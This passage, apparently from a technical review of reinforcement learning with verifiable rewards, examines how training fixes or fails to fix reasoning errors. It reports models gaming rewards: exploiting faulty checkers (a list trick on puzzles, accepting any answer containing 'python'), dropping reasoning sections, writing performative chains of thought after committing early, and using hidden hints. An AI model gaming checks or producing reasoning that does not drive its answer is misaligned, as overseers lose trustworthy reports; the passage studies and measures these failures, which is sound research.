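| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR use this trick. None of the models they classify as trained without RLVR used the trick, including several that failed nearly all the hard puzzles. However, they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and some RLVR models, such as OLMo-3 32B, didn't use the trick either. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 is more informative, because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and did produce a few lists.

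Their training experiment gives much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the ordinary check and the other using the check on renamed trains. In the first run, the scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second run had no gap. The two runs differed only in the check, so the ordinary check must have caused the lists, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

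GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the lists appear mostly on hard puzzles. If seven of eight rollouts try to find a rule and fail, and the eighth writes a list, the list gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy puzzle, most rollouts find a real rule, so a list gets little or no advantage.

A checker can also make many mistakes without teaching the model a trick. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

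$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours right answers, though usually more slowly. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, the checker wrongly accepted responses that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

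Some reward errors are systematic but hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi used program tests that let some faulty code through. They report that this inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems practically unchanged. The model didn't learn to exploit the tests, but the training reward overstated its progress.

It would be easy to write a poor check for the surgeon riddle. A program that only looked for the word "father" in the final answer would accept Claude Sonnet 4's explanation that the boy has two fathers, the surgeon and one who died in the crash. Training would then reinforce that answer, even though it still depends on the famous version of the riddle.

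### Gains that come from something else

Even a large gain from training with correct answers may have little to do with those answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with worse and worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained as follows:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
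| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The box is a LaTeX command that marks the final answer. The worst of these rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them less accurate. They also did little for the Qwen model on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data was collected. Results there ranged from a small loss to a gain of 4.5 points.

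Shao and colleagues point to the Qwen model's existing habit of writing solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its solutions were code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of code to about 90% or more. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching every solution to code and changing nothing else would have raised accuracy to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, and the coin-toss reward produced nearly twice that gain.

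Rewards decided by a coin toss can change a model in a consistent direction, even though the advantages are unrelated to what the rollouts contain. The revised version of the paper, from February 2026, attributes this to GRPO's limit on the size of each change. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% either way. Once the probability falls below 0.68, GRPO ignores further pushes downwards but still allows pushes upwards. It would ignore only upward pushes above the upper limit, but that limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already very likely therefore become more likely. On the altered surgeon riddle, the likely answer may well be "mother".

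#### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen model had already seen the problems in the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a newer set. It also completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025, so gains on AIME 2024 deserve more suspicion than gains on AIME 2025.

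They then generated random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised, and trained on 700 of them at a time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's accuracy.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gain on MATH-500, because the new task also had no word problems to interpret, and its correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Wu and colleagues also found that the standard chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's, lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 only brought the model back to what it could already do without the template.

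Later work hasn't settled the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports memorisation as the cause. It locates layers in Qwen2.5 that trigger memorised answers, and shows that strengthening or weakening certain neurons raises or lowers the gain on contaminated tests. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with both earlier accounts. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it mainly argues that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain. It also argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, but Qwen could still have memorised the test questions.

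*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The effect depended on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that the prompt draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

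Whichever explanation is right, a model trained to fix short-circuit errors hasn't learned much from the correct answers if a coin-toss reward improves its score on altered riddles nearly as much as the real reward does. This control is especially important for Qwen models, and of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

#### The same answers in a new format

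A model can also score higher by writing its answer where the grading program looks for it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four publicly released models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with the original models on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. The original models usually stated their answers in ordinary text, while the trained ones more often put them in a box. Several public grading programs check the box first or check only the box.

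With those programs, training appeared to raise accuracy by 22.5 points on average. When Lyu graded the same responses with a program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place, the gain was only 4.0 points, so about 82% of the apparent improvement was a change of format. When language models read the responses independently, the figure was 77%. Asking in the prompt for a boxed answer reduced the problem only a little.

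Lyu's result strengthens the suspicion that answer format explains part of the transfer that Hou and colleagues measured. But it doesn't mean that 82% of any published gain is false. Lyu chose which grading programs to apply to these tests, and in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from format.

### Scores on the repaired examples

The most direct attempt at a repair comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*. They look for the small part of a network that produces a set of errors and change only that part. The units they work with are rows of weights in the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The method has four steps:

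1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong, and have another language model correct its responses with as few changes as possible.
2. Search for a small set of rows that, when switched off, make the corrected responses more likely without disturbing answers that were already right.
3. Refine the set by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses with the rows switched off, and their scores determine which rows stay off. The weights themselves don't change.
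4. Drop the rows that turn out to be unnecessary, switch the rest back on, and fine-tune only those rows on the corrected responses.

Reinforcement learning therefore decides where to make the change, and supervised fine-tuning makes it. On a set of mixed mathematics errors, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.0% to 75.5% by changing 1.40% of the MLP rows. Here are the results for both models that Liu and colleagues tested, in percent, with separate repairs for mathematics and medicine:

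| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics repair set | 6.0 | 75.5 | 0 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 73 | 77 | 80 | 91 |
| MATH-500 | 48 | 47 | 75 | 78 |
| Eight other tests, average | 62.4 | 61.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Medical repair set | 0 | 81.0 | 3.0 | 78.5 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 59 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Eight other tests, average | 62.4 | 59.8 | 66.6 | 66.8 |

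The 75.5% is accuracy on the whole repair set, and three quarters of that set were training examples. A model that had learned every training example but failed nearly all the others would score about the same. Accuracy on the held-out quarter could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

The broader tests are more informative. In medicine, the repair corrected most of the chosen errors but barely changed accuracy on the exam they came from. In mathematics, Llama improved more than Qwen on the repair set but much less on GSM8K, so the repair-set score poorly predicted the wider gain. Qwen's 11-point gain on GSM8K is the best evidence of a more general change. The scores are whole percentages, so each test may have used only 100 questions, in which case Llama's gain on GSM8K would be four questions.

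Liu and colleagues also tested whether the rows they found were tied to particular wording. They built ten sets of similar problems, five for each model, and found separate rows for each set. Switching these rows off raised average accuracy from 1.8% to 89.0% for Qwen and from 19.6% to 94.2% for Llama. They then rephrased the problems without changing the reasoning and switched off the same rows. Llama's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 74.8%, but Qwen's rose only from 9.8% to 24.8%.

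They take this as a sign that the rows matter for the reasoning itself and not just for the wording of a template. That seems fair for Llama, but most of Qwen's correction disappeared when the wording changed, so it seems much more tied to the original wording.

The method seems to do less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama on the same mathematics errors using LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with less compute, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 73% to 50%. The choice of rows also mattered. Accuracy on the repair examples was at least 90% with the rows that RESCUE had found, and never exceeded 30% when they started from randomly chosen sets of the same size. But these results don't show that a short-circuit error is gone, because Liu and colleagues didn't test whether removing a decisive fact changed the answer.

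### A theorem about shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome rewards push models towards shortcuts as a matter of mathematics. They divide the useful content of a question into a causal feature $C$, the reasoning it requires, and a shortcut feature $S$, such as familiar wording. Their argument rests on two assumptions:

- On the training data, once $S$ is known, $C$ tells us nothing more about the reward $R$. In symbols, $R \perp C \mid S$.
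- The shortcut is much easier to learn than the reasoning.

They conclude from these assumptions that training favours a model whose internal representation depends only on $S$. Such a representation contains no further information about $C$ once $S$ is known, so that part of the theorem is true by definition. The important claim is that training produces such a representation. This depends on the second assumption, which they don't derive from GRPO or any other training method. They instead analyse a simplified objective that balances reward against compression, which they call a "conceptual surrogate".

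The first assumption is also hard to apply because the reward depends on the model's own answer, so whether $C$ helps to predict the reward depends on the model's behavior as well as the training data. The second assumption defines difficulty for a model that starts from random weights, but reinforcement learning starts from a model that can often already do some of the reasoning.

The bound concerns new problems. Let $\eta$ be the share of them on which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning, and let $\delta$ be the smallest average loss on the rest. Then

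$$\text{expected loss} \geq (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Suppose the shortcut works on 80% of new problems and always fails on the others. If we count each wrong answer as a loss of 1, the expected loss is at least 0.2. This bound is correct, but it only restates that a model which always follows the shortcut fails wherever the shortcut does. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the bound because the proof assumes that the model keeps following the shortcut no matter how many examples it sees. Chen and colleagues never measure $\eta$ or $\delta$, so the bound makes no numerical prediction about a real model.

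Their experiment is more useful than the theorem. They changed a rule in 472 mathematics problems, for example by stating that addition comes before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. They then compared models trained with outcome rewards and with process rewards. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model and reward | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 |
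| Qwen2.5-3B, process | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, process | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Models trained with outcome rewards often restated the new rule and then calculated using the old one, which is a clear short-circuit error. Process rewards helped a lot. But the comparison doesn't include the models before this training, so it can't show whether outcome rewards caused the error or merely failed to remove it. Pretraining alone could easily make a model follow the old rule and multiply first.

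The results also contradict the strong form of the theory, in which the model uses only the shortcut. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the changed rule, so such a model should have failed almost every time, but Qwen2.5-7B got 43.6% right after training with outcome rewards. It also did better than the smaller model under both sets of rules, although Chen and colleagues present its larger drop as a sign that scale makes shortcuts worse.

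If a shortcut earns full reward on every training question, outcome rewards do not discourage it, and adding more questions of the same kind won't help. The theory supports this modest conclusion about real training, though it already follows from how GRPO calculates advantages.

### What broader data and better checks can remove

For two of the routes, the failures come mostly from badly designed training, and broader data and better checks would largely prevent them.

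Broader data can break the link between a surface feature and a behaviour, as adding true inventions to Tülu 3's training data did. Balanced cue data works the same way. It also addresses Chen and colleagues' argument, because a shortcut that often fails in training no longer earns full reward. But developers have to know which feature to vary. The LaTeX habit came from a coincidence in one of many datasets, and even SURF finds only the kinds of failure that someone has described.

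Better checks can remove the reward for a trick, as the renamed trains did. Developers can also look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by fuzzing, or feeding a checker many odd inputs to find wrong answers that it accepts. Checking is fairly easy for a riddle with a single short answer, but much harder when a language model does the grading. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained the graders to reject the tricks a model had discovered. This prevented the earlier collapses, but a new search found tricks that still fooled the graders 9% to 31% of the time. Even a perfect check of the final answer would accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

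The other two routes, a memorised test and a score inflated by including the training examples, are measurement problems, so changing the training data or the reward doesn't remove them. Developers need questions that weren't used in the repair, and a comparison training run with random rewards. Some checks take little compute, as when Lyu found the format effect by grading stored responses a second time, without training anything.

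## Whether the written reasoning produces the corrected answer

Training with outcome rewards can correct a model's answer without making that answer depend on the chain of thought. On the altered surgeon riddle, the model may compute the answer "father" before writing any reasoning, then write reasoning that fits it.

Whether the written reasoning produces the answer matters to anyone who reads it to judge whether training has repaired an error. A chain of thought that begins with "the surgeon is the boy's father" is much weaker evidence that the model now uses this decisive fact if the model would have given the same answer without that sentence. When Perplexity's Sonar gave an argument about calories for driving to the car wash, a reader could see that something was wrong. A reader might not see the problem if a patched model wrote the correct argument but still depended on the cue.

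A repair can be real even if the chain of thought plays no part in producing the answer. The altered riddle needs almost no reasoning, so a properly repaired model might get the answer as soon as it reads "the boy's father". Removing the decisive fact from the question therefore remains the better test of a repair, whatever the reasoning looks like.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures of what a chain of thought contributes.

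Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain off after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after the whole chain of $T$ tokens. Then

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

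JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer's probability stays at 95% throughout, CIR is 0. If it jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through, CIR is about 0.36 with base-2 logarithms.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can reach an answer from the written reasoning alone. A program deletes any explicit statement of the answer, and GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

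Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. A chain of thought that starts with "this is a classic riddle about gender bias" and concludes "mother" could score well on both.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the chain short hardly changed the answer. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

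To find out whether the model needed its reasoning, they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, direct answering did about as well as training with reasoning, averaging about 5 points higher. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points ahead. This is good evidence that the measures track whether the model needs its reasoning. It also suggests that low CIR and SR don't always mean a model is doing badly, since on some tasks it had found a way to get the answer without writing the steps.

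The reasoning did become more important on some tasks. Both measures reliably rose where training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy there went from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

One of the MATH examples shows why a reader still has to check the steps. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \geq |x|$ and $y \leq 3 - |x|$, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which aren't in the region. The triangle's area is also 4.5, so the answer would get full marks under an outcome reward. It should fail under a measure like CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning.

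Fine-tuning the model on a small set of reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures substantially. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, using reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The sampling limit could explain these gains if the model almost never wrote useful reasoning on its own.

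### When training drops the reasoning

Developers usually give a reward only if the response contains a marked reasoning section followed by a marked answer. Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, relaxed this rule so that models could alternate between reasoning and answering, or leave out the reasoning section, and still earn the format reward.

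Every run ended with responses that had only an answer section. This happened with six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and logic, and with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The researchers had expected the models to reason at length on hard problems and skip reasoning on easy ones. Accuracy was lower than with the strict format in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 3.6 points. Gemma-3 12B had the largest drop, from 94.6% to 86.4% on school arithmetic.

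The models may not have stopped reasoning as completely as this suggests. The answer section could contain any text, so they may have moved some of their working there. Gemma-3 4B scored 73.1% on school arithmetic under the free format, which would be surprisingly high for such a small model if it wrote no steps. Responses did get much shorter, though.

Sanyal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the reasoning format earned four times the reward. They report that the models still learned the simplest format first and made little progress on the others for 150 to 200 steps, but then began to learn the reasoning format too. This result is weaker than their claim that the collapse persists under the larger reward. A strict format rule avoids the problem, but it guarantees only that there is a reasoning section, not that the answer depends on it.

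The model learned the short format when $\beta$, the weight on GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, was 0.1, but not when it was 0.3. So although the penalty pulls a model back towards a short-circuit error, it can also keep the model writing out its reasoning.

### When the answer becomes fixed

Even a long chain of thought may stop mattering partway through. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains off after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded the probability $p_i$ of its preferred answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

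$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged in one jump. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through that model's chains, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4 26B's. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and further checks, but these rarely changed the answer, so a late "wait, let me check that" is weak evidence that a model has checked anything.

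The steps before the boundary did affect the answer. When the researchers changed a fifth of the numbers in these steps on AIME 2025 problems, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in only 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because in the second test the model could still see the intact first part, while in the first test it saw only the corrupted part. The later text also had some effect, since the answer changed in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong.

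Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning chains where the model failed without reasoning and the reasoning greatly raised its confidence. Their results therefore don't cover questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied activation classifiers to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy recall questions, the classifiers could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the written reasoning was more genuine. Backtracking occurred almost only in responses where the classifiers detected a large shift in the favoured answer. This is more encouraging than Scalena's result, but both can be true, since a model can change its favoured answer early in a response and add empty checks later.

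*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives an example of early commitment. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was asked which of five students had the highest average speed. At the first step, the answer already had a probability of 0.97. The model then wrote ten more steps, calculating every speed correctly. The problem comes from MATH-500, so the model may have memorised the answer.

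#### The effect of difficulty

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of difficulty by planting errors. They took chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to a right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. Here is how often the model then reached a wrong answer:

| Test | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answer after a planted error |
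|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Planting numerical errors on GSM8K and verbal errors on the other tests doesn't explain the pattern, because the rate was 64.5% when Jia and Mu planted numerical errors in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

A model can overlook one wrong number and still rely on the other steps, so their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks, making it useless to a reader, goes too far. But models clearly rely less on their reasoning when a task is easier, and how easy a task is depends on the model. An altered riddle is hard for a model that keeps answering "mother", and the opening of its reasoning may well decide the answer. Once training has made "father" the usual answer, the riddle is easy and the reasoning may no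 longer decide the answer. If so, the reasoning would become less informative just when a developer wants to use it to confirm the repair.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can make a model's reasoning more useful for monitoring, though this depends heavily on the training data. The improvement was associated with more attention to the prompt, not with a stronger dependence on the reasoning. More attention to the prompt is what fixing a short-circuit error requires, but it can correct the answer without relying on the written steps.

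### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Several methods are meant to train a model's reasoning as well as its answer. Some of their developers ran related tests, but none has trained a model against one kind of short-circuit error and then measured whether it resists another.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, observe that a model often commits to an answer early and then justifies it, which they call premature confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, reasoning chains with premature confidence contained 0.47 flaws on average, against 0.17 for chains whose confidence grew gradually. The difference was much smaller on three harder tests, where chains with premature confidence had 1.1 to 1.3 times as many flaws.

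OpenAI's o3-mini identified the flaws, and it may have flagged some sound reasoning by mistake. In one example, the question is which idea a man called James might not like. The model being checked writes that he would probably favour a "control model", then answers "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but ruling out something James likes is a valid step towards finding something he doesn't.

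Their training method, progressive confidence shaping, adds four steps to GRPO:

1. After GRPO has calculated the advantages, a program cuts each rollout's chain of thought at six points, from 0% to 100% of its length.
2. At each point, the model has to answer immediately, ten times. The share of correct answers is its confidence $c_k$ at that point.
3. The program multiplies the six values by fixed weights and adds them up to get a penalty $P$.
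4. It subtracts the penalty from the advantage of every token in the rollout.

In symbols,

$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Early confidence raises the penalty and late confidence lowers it. With $\eta = 1$, some simple patterns change the advantage as follows:

| When the forced answers are right | Change in advantage |
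|---|---|
| At all six points | 0 |
| At none of them | 0 |
| From 20% onwards | +0.5 |
| From 60% onwards | +0.9 |
| Only at 100% | +0.5 |
| Up to 40%, then wrong | −0.9 |

Because the weights add up to zero, a rollout that is right from the start misses the bonus but isn't penalized. The heaviest penalty goes to reasoning that leads the model away from a right answer, which would discourage a chain that starts from "father" and ends at "mother". The method also gives a training signal even when all the rollouts are correct.

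On easy questions, though, the bonus could wrongly favour rollouts that correct the mistake later. Suppose a model leans towards "mother" before it starts writing. The rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 if the model notices the father in the first sentences, and 0.9 if it notices him halfway through. Gai and colleagues didn't train on questions of this kind.

Here are their main results, in percent:

| Model | Test | GRPO | GRPO with shaping |
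|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025, pass@64 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science questions | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, easier | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, harder | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science questions | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard mathematics | 32.2 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science questions | 71.7 | 77.5 |

Most of the gains are modest, and the one on AIME is two problems out of 30. The largest is 42 points, on the harder version of Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Part of that gain came from partial credit, since a rollout that ends with a wrong answer can still earn a bonus if its forced answers along the way were right. When Gai and colleagues applied the shaping only to correct rollouts, the gain was still large, at 24 points. The share of correct solutions with flawed reasoning also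 fell, from 23.5% to 9.2%.

They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning produces more premature confidence on hard problems, which seems to contradict Jia and Mu. But their score for Countdown counts only right answers. A model that is wrong at all six points gets the same score as one that is right at all six, so frequent failure can look like premature confidence.

The experiment that came closest to testing an unseen cue added misleading hints to mathematics questions. After shaping, the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the hint in 22.2% of its reasoning chains on AIME, up from 15.2%, and in 8.2% on a set of harder arithmetic problems, up from 5.4%. Most chains still didn't mention the hint, and these rates don't measure whether the model resisted it.

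An earlier method, *PACR* (2025), also rewards rising confidence in the correct answer. Its simpler version bases the reward on the share of steps that raise this confidence, and doesn't penalise the others.

#### Scrambling the steps

CIR can also serve as a reward. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added it to the outcome reward, the reasoning became more important with no clear loss of accuracy on the trained tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a loss of accuracy on new tasks. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Accuracy on the new puzzles was 37.0% before training, 41.8% after training with outcome rewards, and 34.2% when the reward included CIR. On new examples of the trained puzzles, CIR lowered accuracy by just 2 points, which would explain why the problem did not show up in the earlier experiments.

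They argue that cutting a chain of reasoning short also removes information, so the reward can encourage less informative reasoning and less self-correction. Their own method keeps every step but shuffles the order. If shuffling makes the original answer much less probable, the answer probably depended on the steps building on each other. Among the correct rollouts in a group, those with the largest drop in probability get the most extra reward.

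With this reward, accuracy on the five new puzzles was 46.8%, or 25 more problems out of 500 than with outcome rewards alone, so the method improved performance on unseen tasks. But these puzzles tested general puzzle skill and didn't measure whether the model had stopped following a familiar cue.

### Down-weighting examples that teach only the answer

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART), which works on the training examples instead. SART is designed for supervised training, where some examples may teach a model what to answer without teaching it how to reason to that answer.

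SART looks at the gradient of each example, the direction in which that example would change the model's parameters. It calculates two numbers. $A$ is the similarity between this direction and the one that would most improve results on a separate validation set. $R$ is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the answer tokens and not from the reasoning tokens. The example's shortcut score and its weight in training are

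$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with $A = 0$ and $R = 0.7$ has a score of 0.5, so it gets only 22% of its normal weight. SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It halves the part from the answer tokens and removes the part along the validation direction. The removal makes sense when an example's gradient points against that direction, but the published rule also applies when the gradient points weakly in the right direction, and then it removes the useful part.

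The experiments used a model with 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Qwen2.5-3B, and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training labels depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. On test cases where a task's shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy averaged 19.4% across the three tasks with ordinary training and 87.9% with SART.

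This is a large improvement, but the validation set followed the true rule, so SART had clean examples to guide it. Cao and colleagues describe shortcut examples as usually correctly labelled, whereas here the shortcut labels were wrong whenever the two rules disagreed, so SART may have succeeded partly by finding bad labels. The tests broke the same shortcut that was in the training data, so they don't show whether SART corrects other errors. Nobody has combined the method with reinforcement learning.

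### Detecting early commitment

If shortcuts make a model commit early, a program could look for them without understanding the reasoning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built such a detector, ConfLens, which doesn't need to know the right answer. After each step of the chain, it makes the model start its answer and measures commitment by how strongly the next-token probabilities favour a few tokens. It averages this commitment over the chain and flags the response if the average is above a threshold.

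Zhang and colleagues tested it on three kinds of shortcut:

- An open hint, in which the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer.
- A hidden hint, such as a question number that is secretly the answer. The model learned to use it during RLVR.
- A faulty check that also accepts certain wrong answers, for example any number divisible by 5. This is a form of reward hacking.

A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the faulty check. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, ConfLens ranked a random shortcut response above a random honest one 78% of the time for open hints and roughly 90% of the time for the other two cases. On programming questions, it did so between 64% and 77% of the time. On mathematics, it also did better than GPT-4o, which looked for signs of cheating in the text of the reasoning.

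ConfLens doesn't learn from examples of shortcuts, so its success on three kinds of shortcut is the best evidence that any of these methods works beyond a single error. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on validation data and didn't test whether a threshold chosen for one kind of shortcut works for an unseen kind. All three shortcuts came from a leaked answer or a faulty check, and none came from the wording of a familiar question.

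The mathematics tests used only challenging questions, where an early answer is suspicious. On the altered surgeon riddle, a repaired model that immediately infers that the surgeon is the father would settle on its answer as early as one that has memorised "father", so ConfLens would probably flag both.
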